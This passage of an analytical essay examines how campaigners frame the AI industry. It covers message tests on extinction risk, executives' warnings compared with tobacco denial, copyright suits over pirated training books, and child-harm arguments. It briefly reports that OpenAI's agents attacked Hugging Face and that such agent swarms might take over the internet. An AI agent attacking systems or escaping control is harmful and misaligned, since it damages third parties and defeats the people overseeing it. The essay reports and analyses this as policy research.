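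The methods explain part of the difference. Wilson's readers considered one argument, while participants in the Clearer Thinking study worked through 16 dangers in a row. Wilson also had no comparison group, as Clearer Thinking did, so it is hard to tell whether the article persuaded readers or they only gave the answer that seemed expected.

The best evidence that warnings of catastrophe can change opinion comes from political scientists at the University of Zurich, who ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about present threats. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which otherwise argues against the extinction message, the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned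 about immediate harms. The Social Change Lab trial offers discouraging evidence on whether such warnings make people more willing to act.

### Before and after Hugging Face

The Argument's poll, the British trial and the Harvard survey all took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages as the story came out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women rated scripts about AI risk.

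The first-round script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. The company had disclosed the attack about a month earlier, but most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both liberals and conservatives, and says that a danger people had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible.

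The result is promising but weakly documented. The firm's summary gives no scores, number of participants or sponsor. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, and added the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. If Engagious recruited new people for August, as is usual, the participants differed between rounds too. In a randomised trial, Engagious could have shown the two versions to similar groups in the same week.

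Still, the result fits Seismic's best explanation. If extinction failed as a message because it resembled nothing that had ever happened, a real attack by real software should help. Films were less of an obstacle than Seismic had feared. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that *The Terminator* and similar films encouraged people to treat the danger as a superhero plot. When Engagious acknowledged the resemblance, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* themselves, and the firm thought the films gave them a familiar point of reference.

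Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe. Seismic had proposed a similar route from everyday harms to larger ones, but as a way to get safety laws passed. It hoped the testing, audits and liability rules that governments adopt for everyday harms would later help with catastrophic ones, but admitted that campaigns might stall at something as small as parental controls.

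The July round also raised doubts about whether campaigners need people to believe in catastrophe. Participants backed six policies whether or not they feared it, including mandatory reports of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" and safety tests by the Department of Energy. But all six are fairly modest, and none is the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI and the Superintelligence Statement call for. People who support incident reports without fearing extinction might well reject a ban.

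It is less clear how far the attack has changed opinion outside a focus group. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that anxiety about AI had reached all-time highs. To explain why a warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, had spread further than earlier ones, its journalist pointed to Hugging Face and to worries about data centres and jobs. That is one reporter's interpretation. The focus groups are a reason for some caution, because people who have never heard of an event can't have changed their minds about it.

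### Why the tests disagree

Some of these apparently conflicting results are compatible. In Clearer Thinking's survey, people rated each of 16 concerns separately, and 15 scored above the midpoint on average. MaxDiff ranks concerns only relative to each other, so existential risk can worry most people and still rank at the bottom.

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady, with about 60 percent of people concerned in various polls. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports, citing Seismic, that such concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Those can't both describe the same trend. The most likely explanation is that someone compared answers to different questions, so neither figure is a safe basis for saying that warnings have stopped working.

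Most of the sponsors also have an interest in the results. Soares wants readers to accept his book's argument, and his survey found that they do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, setting pro-safety statements against pro-innovation ones. According to Safe to Say, an anonymous website that collects message research, the pro-safety statements won by a factor of five to seven on every question. Margins that large suggest that the pro-innovation statements were worded in a way that would appeal to few people. Similarly, Engagious wrote both the pro-safety script and the optimistic script that lost to it.

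Seismic had the opposite interest, which makes its main result more believable. Its staff and their allies fear extinction themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger first moved people like them to act. They had good reason to welcome a finding that the same warning worked on everyone else. Their enthusiasm for messages about jobs and children deserves more scepticism, since the people who wrote those messages also offer a strategy built on them.

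Researchers also define success differently. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and to explain how people could design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This is close to advising against the whole rogue-industry frame. An organisation may be right to avoid villains if it wants the public to understand a technology, but naming them may be right for a petition, where anger helps gather signatures.

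### Danger or permission?

None of these tests separates the complaint about consent from the fear of the danger, though several come close. Seismic found that people experienced AI as something that "happens to them", and 42 percent of its respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. In Clearer Thinking's survey, authoritarian control came third, concentration of power fifth, and handing decisions over to AI seventh, all ahead of superintelligence. People may care more about who is in charge than about how intelligent AI becomes, but given the margins of error, only authoritarian control's lead over superintelligence is secure.

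Large majorities also favor oversight of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89 percent of Britons want an independent regulator with real enforcement powers, and that 84 percent worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But a regulator appointed by ministers is not the same as public consent, and someone who wants the companies policed because AI frightens him may not object to experts deciding the matter without him.

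Disputes over data centres, which look like the clearest case of people rejecting something they never agreed to, are also about higher electricity bills, noise and the loss of water. Residents may be angry about the bill and say "nobody asked us" because it sounds more respectable. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against such projects, and one of the six policies in the Engagious tests would give citizens more say over them. The essay on extinction uses these disputes to support its own charge that corporations and investors are settling everyone's future without asking. Residents, however, have a council that can refuse a data centre, and no such body decides whether OpenAI may train its next model.

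An experiment could separate the two motives by keeping the danger the same and changing only who approved the project. Participants would read about a company's AI project in an imaginary country. Half would read that experts put the chance of a national disaster at 1 in 10,000, and the other half that the chance was 1 in 20. Within each half, some would read that the company had gone ahead on its own, and the rest that voters had approved the project in a referendum after a long public debate. Everyone would then say whether the company had done wrong, how angry they were and whether the government should stop the project.

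If people object to the lack of permission, they should condemn the company much less after a referendum, even though the project is just as dangerous. If they object only to the danger, the referendum should make little difference. The design would also test whether people mind missing consent more as the risk grows, as Thomson's comparison of the gas stove with Russian roulette suggests. If they do, the referendum should reduce condemnation much more at 1 in 20 than at 1 in 10,000.

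That comparison needs a large sample. With 5,000 people in each of the four groups and opinion split about evenly, the overall effect of the referendum would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between its effects at the two levels of danger would have a margin of about 2.8 points, because it combines the sampling error of all four groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin for that difference would be about 6 points, too wide to detect any but a large difference.

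A referendum in an imaginary country is very different from a campaign leaflet, so campaigners would also need to test their actual words. One group would read a warning about AI, and a second would read the same warning followed by "no one voted for this". A third would read the warning followed by a different accusation of the same length, for example that the companies are doing it for profit, and a fourth would read nothing about AI. The third group is needed because "no one voted for this" raises the issue of consent but also implies that somebody is to blame, and the blame may be what makes people angry. The researchers should offer a real petition afterwards, and ask the same people to rank their main concerns a month later, when the first reaction has worn off.

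Cost is a minor obstacle to testing these messages. Social Change Lab's funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for message experiments, or a little over $8 each. At that price, recruiting 20,000 people would cost about $165,000. If "no one voted for this" did no better than the line about profit, campaigners could conclude that people respond to having someone to blame, and that the consent charge is one of several ways to provide that.

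## What happens to the charge when AI companies give the warnings themselves?

Tobacco campaigners waited decades for the internal papers that showed what executives knew, while campaigners against AI developers can read similar admissions on the executives' own websites. This makes one part of the rogue-industry frame easy to prove, that the people building frontier models know about the danger. But the charge that hurt tobacco most was deception, which is hard to make against a company that publicly warns about the danger.

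### Denial and disclosure

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research on the dangers of smoking. According to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), they decided to call for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to pay for research. Tobacco executives first acknowledged the hazards under oath in January 1998, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026).

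The heads of the leading AI developers signed the extinction statement in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI companies had to talk about the dangers, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but neither talked about them nor prevented them. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026). He offered this as a reason for regulation, but he also conceded the campaigners' premise that nobody authorised the risk.

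By Amodei's own account, the cigarette companies kept quiet about the dangers of their products and failed to prevent them. An AI company that gives warnings avoids only the first failure. Its warnings also help people less than a cigarette company's would have in 1954. A smoker who learned the truth could quit, so an honest warning would have let him make a more informed choice, but someone who reads Amodei's essays cannot opt out of superintelligence.

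### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the big AI companies published an open letter. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

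The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so it was hardly a revolt. Meta was less united. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

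In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that every developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

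Altman agreed on pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker proposal, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

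### They know, and they go on

To campaigners, the obvious reading of these warnings is that the executives have confessed. Stone's causal stories suggest that a rogue, unlike a bungler, knows about the harm. If so, Amodei has supplied the evidence against himself. He wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that the industry has to slow down, which implies that its present pace is too fast.

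The companies' conduct supports this reading. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but points out that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, made a similar objection in *On The Adolescence of Technology* to an earlier essay in which Amodei warned of catastrophe, then committed himself to the race because others would run it anyway.

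Some of the people who left make the same complaint. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Rogelberg.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. If so, a careful developer that pulls the others along makes everyone safer than if it had never existed. This answers the comparison with Russian roulette, where a player's skill doesn't change the odds. It does not answer the complaint about permission. A surgeon who warns that an operation could kill the patient is not reckless, but however skilled she is, she still needs the patient's consent.

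### A race that nobody can leave

The July letter's signatories blamed competition, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI called it a "deadly race" that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports. On this account, the executives' candour is a sign of good faith, and they are asking for limits on all of them because restraint by one would achieve little.

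Part of this is true. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, so Amodei has good reason to say that some kinds of coordination need government support. Russell, a critic of the companies, also thinks their chief executives are trapped.

But the companies also affect the pace of the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September without a treaty or a law, so a company evidently can slow down by itself, at least for a while.

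A fair test of a company's good faith is whether it backs rules that would bind it, and Anthropic does fairly well on this test. In June 2026 Amodei said that outside parties should have to test new models and that the government should have the power to block dangerous ones, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. In February the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation. The group opposed political groups backed by OpenAI's investors, which is a reason not to credit the whole industry with good faith.

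### Warnings as advertising

Critics who doubt the warnings usually make two accusations together. They say that talk of extinction makes the software seem more valuable by implying that it is powerful enough to end civilisation. They also say that it steers regulators towards distant dangers, or towards rules that only rich companies can meet.

Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, makes the accusation about steering. In early 2023 European legislators were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement and praising American companies' voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. He doubts there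 was a secret meeting like the one in 1953, and thinks the executives simply saw that the story worked.

The timing fits the charge, but other evidence doesn't. The signatories build the most capable general-purpose models, and the final AI Act placed extra duties on those models, so the alarm brought them new burdens. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the moratorium letter. The strongest case for hypocrisy is Musk, who signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

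The claim about inflating the product has a similar weakness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, criticizes each of the argument's premises and offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom, that ChatGPT impressed people. The money then made researchers more worried. It would also be odd for OpenAI to stop its staff from talking about risk if talk of extinction was its marketing plan. Yet in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

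Employees who resign are harder to explain as salesmen. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, according to NDTV.

The accusation is strongest when the warnings come with a particular remedy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get rivals' open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta was giving away such models, so he had an interest too. Karpf argues that Amodei's three steps all benefit Anthropic. He expects evaluators who work at the company for a fifth of its salaries to end up applying for jobs there, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He writes that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose huge fines.

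That is a good objection to voluntary evaluators. It is less fair to Amodei, whom Karpf accuses of wanting the industry to regulate itself, because his own essay also calls on governments to make the evaluators compulsory for other frontier developers. Still, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A company that wants outsiders to inspect its models should find it easy to give a government institute access.

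The former British minister Darren Jones suggested that the quarrel may not matter much for policy. He wrote that opinions ranged from predictions of the end of humanity to "marketing hype" before a share sale, and that "either way, governments must now step in", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

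The distraction charge is partly a claim about ordinary people's attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three University of Zurich experiments that tested this claim in 2024. Separate groups read headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, and a fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

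The headlines about catastrophe raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause one by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Whichever headlines they had read, people rated present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than catastrophe.

One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment, and in the first, the catastrophe headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for present harm. Overall, a few headlines do not seem to distract people from present harms, or not by enough to notice.

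The experiments cannot settle Kayser-Bril's charge, because it concerns legislators. A survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend that time on the other danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against the distraction of individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute alleges a similar diversion inside Anthropic, whose safety policy, in her view, has always focused on future catastrophes and given too little attention to ordinary chatbot errors and misuse.

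### Can the public tell the companies apart?

A company can earn credit for candour only if people know which company was candid. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a poll, taken between 23 March and 3 April, in which 1,087 adults gave spoken, open-ended answers. Most had little to say about the six AI companies named in the poll because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Favourability scores for individual developers therefore rest on the minority who have real opinions. The computer industry was among the best rated in Gallup's August 2025 survey, but that category is too broad to show what people think of OpenAI.

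People did respond when pollsters told them a story. In it, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Members of both parties praised Anthropic. A 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." Much of this response came from the wording, which cast one company as principled and the other as its replacement. But a few people had admired the refusal before the pollsters raised it, including a woman who told Slingshot Strategies that she did not want an AI maker that would "bow down to anybody".

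They admired a refusal that lost the company a customer, but were much less impressed by warnings alone. The pollsters quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many people took it seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk, and several said, unprompted, that he was building the thing he warned about. Conservatives in Engagious's first round of focus groups were also unmoved by warnings from company heads.

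### Earlier companies that broke ranks

Companies in stigmatised industries have tried to stand apart before. Philip Morris did so with "Think. Don't Smoke", which admitted nothing about the company.

BP is a closer match for Anthropic, because in 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, broke with the other big oil companies and accepted that the industry should act on climate change. In 2000 BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", although nearly all its revenue still came from oil and gas. In 2010 its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill.

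BP's green advertising seems to have protected it somewhat even after the spill. The economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings found that BP's American petrol stations lost sales and profit margin, but that prices fell less where people had seen more of the advertising. A reputation for responsibility can therefore soften the punishment for a disaster, so companies have reason to want that reputation and campaigners have reason to worry about it.

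BP's promises did not last as long as its advertising. In 2020 it promised to cut oil and gas production by 40 percent within ten years, but it weakened the target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, when investors wanted higher returns. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause lasted less than three years. Its embedded evaluators are also there at the company's invitation, and that will not change unless Congress passes the kind of law Amodei says he wants.

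## Do people see AI training as theft from artists and writers?

Writers, artists and musicians accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other developers of training models on books, pictures and songs without asking or paying the people who made them, and many call this theft. Anthropic could answer complaints about superintelligence by pointing to its own warnings, but it had no such reply for novelists who found their books in its files.

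The accusation of theft suits a rogue-industry frame better than the warning about extinction does. Everybody knows what stealing is, and the accusation concerns something the companies have already done, so nobody has to believe a forecast. The victims are also identifiable, and some are famous. The 13 authors who sued Meta included Ta-Nehisi Coates, Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, as Publishers Weekly reported.

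The harm is involuntary by Lawrence's tests, and company records suggest that managers knew what they were doing. The case is weakest on universality, because most people have never sold a book or a song and may like a chatbot trained on both. The missing consent is also narrower than consent to a risk, because a developer can ask a novelist for permission and pay her.

### Open letters and strikes

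In July 2023 thousands of writers, including Margaret Atwood, signed an Authors Guild letter asking AI companies to get permission to use their work and to pay for past and future use. In October 2024 Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, published a one-sentence statement against unlicensed training. Tens of thousands of people have signed it.

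The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of unions, record companies and other creative bodies formed in 2023. In January 2026 hundreds of artists, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, backed its slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation".

American film writers and actors made AI a central issue in their 2023 strikes against the studios. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI in scripts but left the question of training unresolved. The actors won a right to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. Both groups' complaints were against employers who might use AI, so the strikes did little to cast AI developers as thieves.

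### A judge's word for it

The strongest material for the theft frame came from a June 2025 court ruling in a case that three authors had brought against Anthropic. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) says that Anthropic could have bought books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Amodei called "legal/practice/business slog". Early in 2021 the co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books that he knew were pirated, and the company went on to collect more than seven million pirated copies. In a later ruling, the *Order on Class Certification*, Alsup wrote that Mann downloaded the books "to avoid the trouble of paying for them".

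Alsup nevertheless ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, because it turned them into something very different. Fair use is copying that American law allows without permission, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. From 2024 Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and he allowed that too. But he refused to excuse the pirated library, and ordered a trial on it.

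Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion. The deal covers more than 482,000 books, at up to $3,000 each. A different judge approved it on 20 July 2026, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). The judge rejected objections that it was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

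Campaigners can therefore say that a judge accused an AI company of stealing, but not that he called training theft. It is a mistake to think that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for training on authors' books. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, attacked the ruling on training and welcomed the one on piracy.

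Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided the authors' case against Meta. He wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that training on protected work without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He ruled for Meta only because these authors had offered no evidence of that. According to the record, Meta also knew that permission could be bought. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the company found that publishers generally didn't hold the rights.

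Thomson Reuters, the copyright owner, won the first appeal ruling on AI training on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had trained a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, on summaries written by Westlaw's editors. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that the court called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and left the question of generative AI open. The consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). The ruling gives authors a useful precedent, but a multinational is a poor choice of victim for a public campaign.

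### "Make It Fair"

British campaigners targeted Keir Starmer's government, which in December 2024 proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation on the proposal, newspapers across the country carried the same "Make It Fair" message on their front pages. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album whose track titles together formed the message that the government must not legalise "music theft".

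News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) reports that 88 percent of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the consultation's online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Three percent backed the government's preferred option, an opt-out. Campaigners had urged people to respond, so the result shows how well creators had organised but is weak evidence of public opinion. It was still embarrassing for ministers, who announced on 18 March 2026 that they no longer preferred the opt-out.

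The campaign stopped a law that creators feared, but it has not won the one they want. Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) explains that the government now accepts that much AI development would probably infringe copyright if companies did it in Britain without permission. The big developers mostly train their models elsewhere. Getty Images' case against Stability AI raises the question of whether they may bring those models into Britain, and Lewis Silkin does not expect the appeal court to answer it before 2027.

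Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, convened a summit in Manchester at the end of October to launch draft principles based on permission from copyright owners. Earlier that month, the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). At the start of December, the government had still not formally ruled out a copyright exception for commercial AI training.

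### What the public agrees to

The *UK AI Compass* is the clearest poll, for which YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults on behalf of Diffusion and the Minderoo Foundation. In a forced choice, 70 percent said that creators must give permission and be paid when their work trains AI. People can support this principle of fairness without regarding AI training as theft. In the published summary, the accusation of theft comes from an illustrator, one of the alleged victims, who says the companies are "straight-up stealing from us".

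The answer also combines permission with payment, so we can't tell from it which of them people care about. A levy on AI companies would satisfy people who would be content with payment, but those who care about permission would still think a company had wronged a writer if it paid her for work she would have refused to let it use.

Few of the people who agree act on it. A petition to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*) had 10,463 signatures at, or some weeks before, its planned closing date in October 2026. It needed 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. The 70 percent of British adults who agree number more than 35 million, though an obscure petition is a hard test of their willingness to act, and disclosure is a less emotive cause than theft.

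American evidence is less direct. Plagiarism came only ninth in Clearer Thinking's survey, but that question measured worry, not views on who should be paid. Neither Seismic's MaxDiff test nor the reported scores from Social Change Lab's trial covered theft, so neither shows whether "they stole it" persuades better than "they will take your job". A campaigner could find out cheaply by adding a theft message to a similar trial.

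### Learning, copying and stealing

The companies usually argue that a model learns from books as a person does. Alsup accepted this, and wrote that authors who feared a flood of competing works might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because teaching schoolchildren doesn't create a product that lets one person produce countless books with hardly any effort. He thought Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would survive such competition, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would not.

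Chhabria has the stronger argument, at least on the harm. The analogy also leaves out the copying. Anthropic copied each book it selected into a training set, cleaned the text, converted it into numbers and copied it again repeatedly during training. People can reasonably disagree about whether that copying was wrong.

A better objection is that copying is not quite theft, since the author still has her book. In 1985 the US Supreme Court overturned a bootlegger's conviction for transporting stolen goods because his unlicensed Elvis Presley records infringed copyright but were not stolen property. In the 2000s film companies told teenagers that downloading a film was like stealing a car, and many laughed at the comparison. Some people who now hear AI companies called thieves grew up on pirated music. The word "theft" fits Anthropic's library of pirated books better than it fits training, because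 the company took copies it could have bought.

Critics also point out that older industries profit from the accusation of theft. Vigdor's *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement* reports that authors have to share the money with their publishers, and that some accuse the publishers of trying to squeeze them out. NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout* says that textbook authors receive only 10 to 15 percent. The novelist April Henry, who has 22 books in the settlement, expects about $20,000 or more, instead of the $66,000 she would have received at the full $3,000 a book. In Britain, a few publishers are reportedly earning millions from AI deals that their authors cannot opt out of. This does not make the original taking any better, but it gives AI companies an easy reply when a publisher speaks for writers.

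### What a payment settles

Most of the campaigns ask AI companies to license the work they use. The copyright expert Simon Huston writes in *AI giants rely on British creativity. They should pay for it* (LBC) that he does not want to stop AI companies from using British work and hopes to build a "thriving market" for it. Chhabria noted that a company that loses a fair use case will often just have to pay, and he called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology.

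A licensing market may be hard to build. In *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Authors Alliance cites evidence that the cost and logistics of licensing would be prohibitive, and doubts that licensing would encourage human creativity anyway. If only the richest developers can afford licences, the charge of theft could protect them from smaller rivals.

Where payment is possible, it weakens the rogue-industry frame. The tobacco companies stayed disreputable after their 1998 settlement because their cigarettes were just as deadly as before, but a developer that licenses every book it uses has stopped doing what its accusers complained of. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026) reports that authors began receiving payments from Anthropic in November 2026. It also reports that the company raised about $93.5 billion when it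 went public, so investors evidently did not regard it as an outcast. The $1.5 billion settlement equals 1.6 percent of the amount raised.

The settlement leaves part of the dispute open because it gives Anthropic no permission to train on the authors' books in future. Anthropic may not need permission if other judges follow Alsup. It could then legally buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars, scan it and train on it, and the author would get nothing. That would fall short of what 70 percent of the British sample asked for.

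Some writers have a complaint that licensing would not resolve. In a survey of British novelists by the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett, 59 percent said they knew AI companies had trained on their work without permission or payment, and 51 percent thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. A fee compensates novelists for the use of their existing books but does not help them sell new ones. That grievance is about jobs, and many people who are not writers share it.

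## How far does harm to children carry a case against an industry?

An AI developer can settle with a novelist by asking her permission and paying her, because she is an adult who can decide what her work is worth. Children can't give that kind of permission. Most countries let them out of contracts and forbid shops to sell them cigarettes, because they don't yet understand what they would be agreeing to. A company that harms a child therefore can't defend itself by saying that its customer knowingly took the risk, though it may still blame the parents.

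The argument from harm to children also covers adult smokers, because most became dependent in their teens. David Kessler, who headed the FDA in the 1990s (and was not the judge in the racketeering case), built his campaign on this point. In a speech at Columbia Law School he called nicotine addiction "a pediatric disease". Senator Paul Simon (1995) commended the description to his colleagues in *Dr. David A. Kessler's Speech on Tobacco*. According to the Harvard Gazette (2001), Kessler later told an audience that hardly anyone who reaches 21 without smoking ever starts, and that his agency had unknowingly targeted the industry's defence. By 1998 he considered protecting children the government's most effective argument, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported.

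### Joe Camel

R. J. Reynolds introduced its cartoon camel to American smokers in 1988. In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published two studies that made the character notorious.

Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991), in *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, asked 229 children at ten preschools in Georgia to match 22 logos, shown one at a time, to 12 products pictured on a board. A child who guessed would be right about 8 percent of the time. Thirty percent of three-year-olds and 91 percent of six-year-olds matched Joe Camel with a cigarette. About the same share of six-year-olds recognized the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse logo, a comparison officials were still repeating in 1997.

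The 91 percent was only 21 of 23 six-year-olds. Recognising the camel also doesn't mean a child wants to smoke. *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995) describes a similar test, in which older children knew the characters better and liked most of the products more, but did not like cigarettes more.

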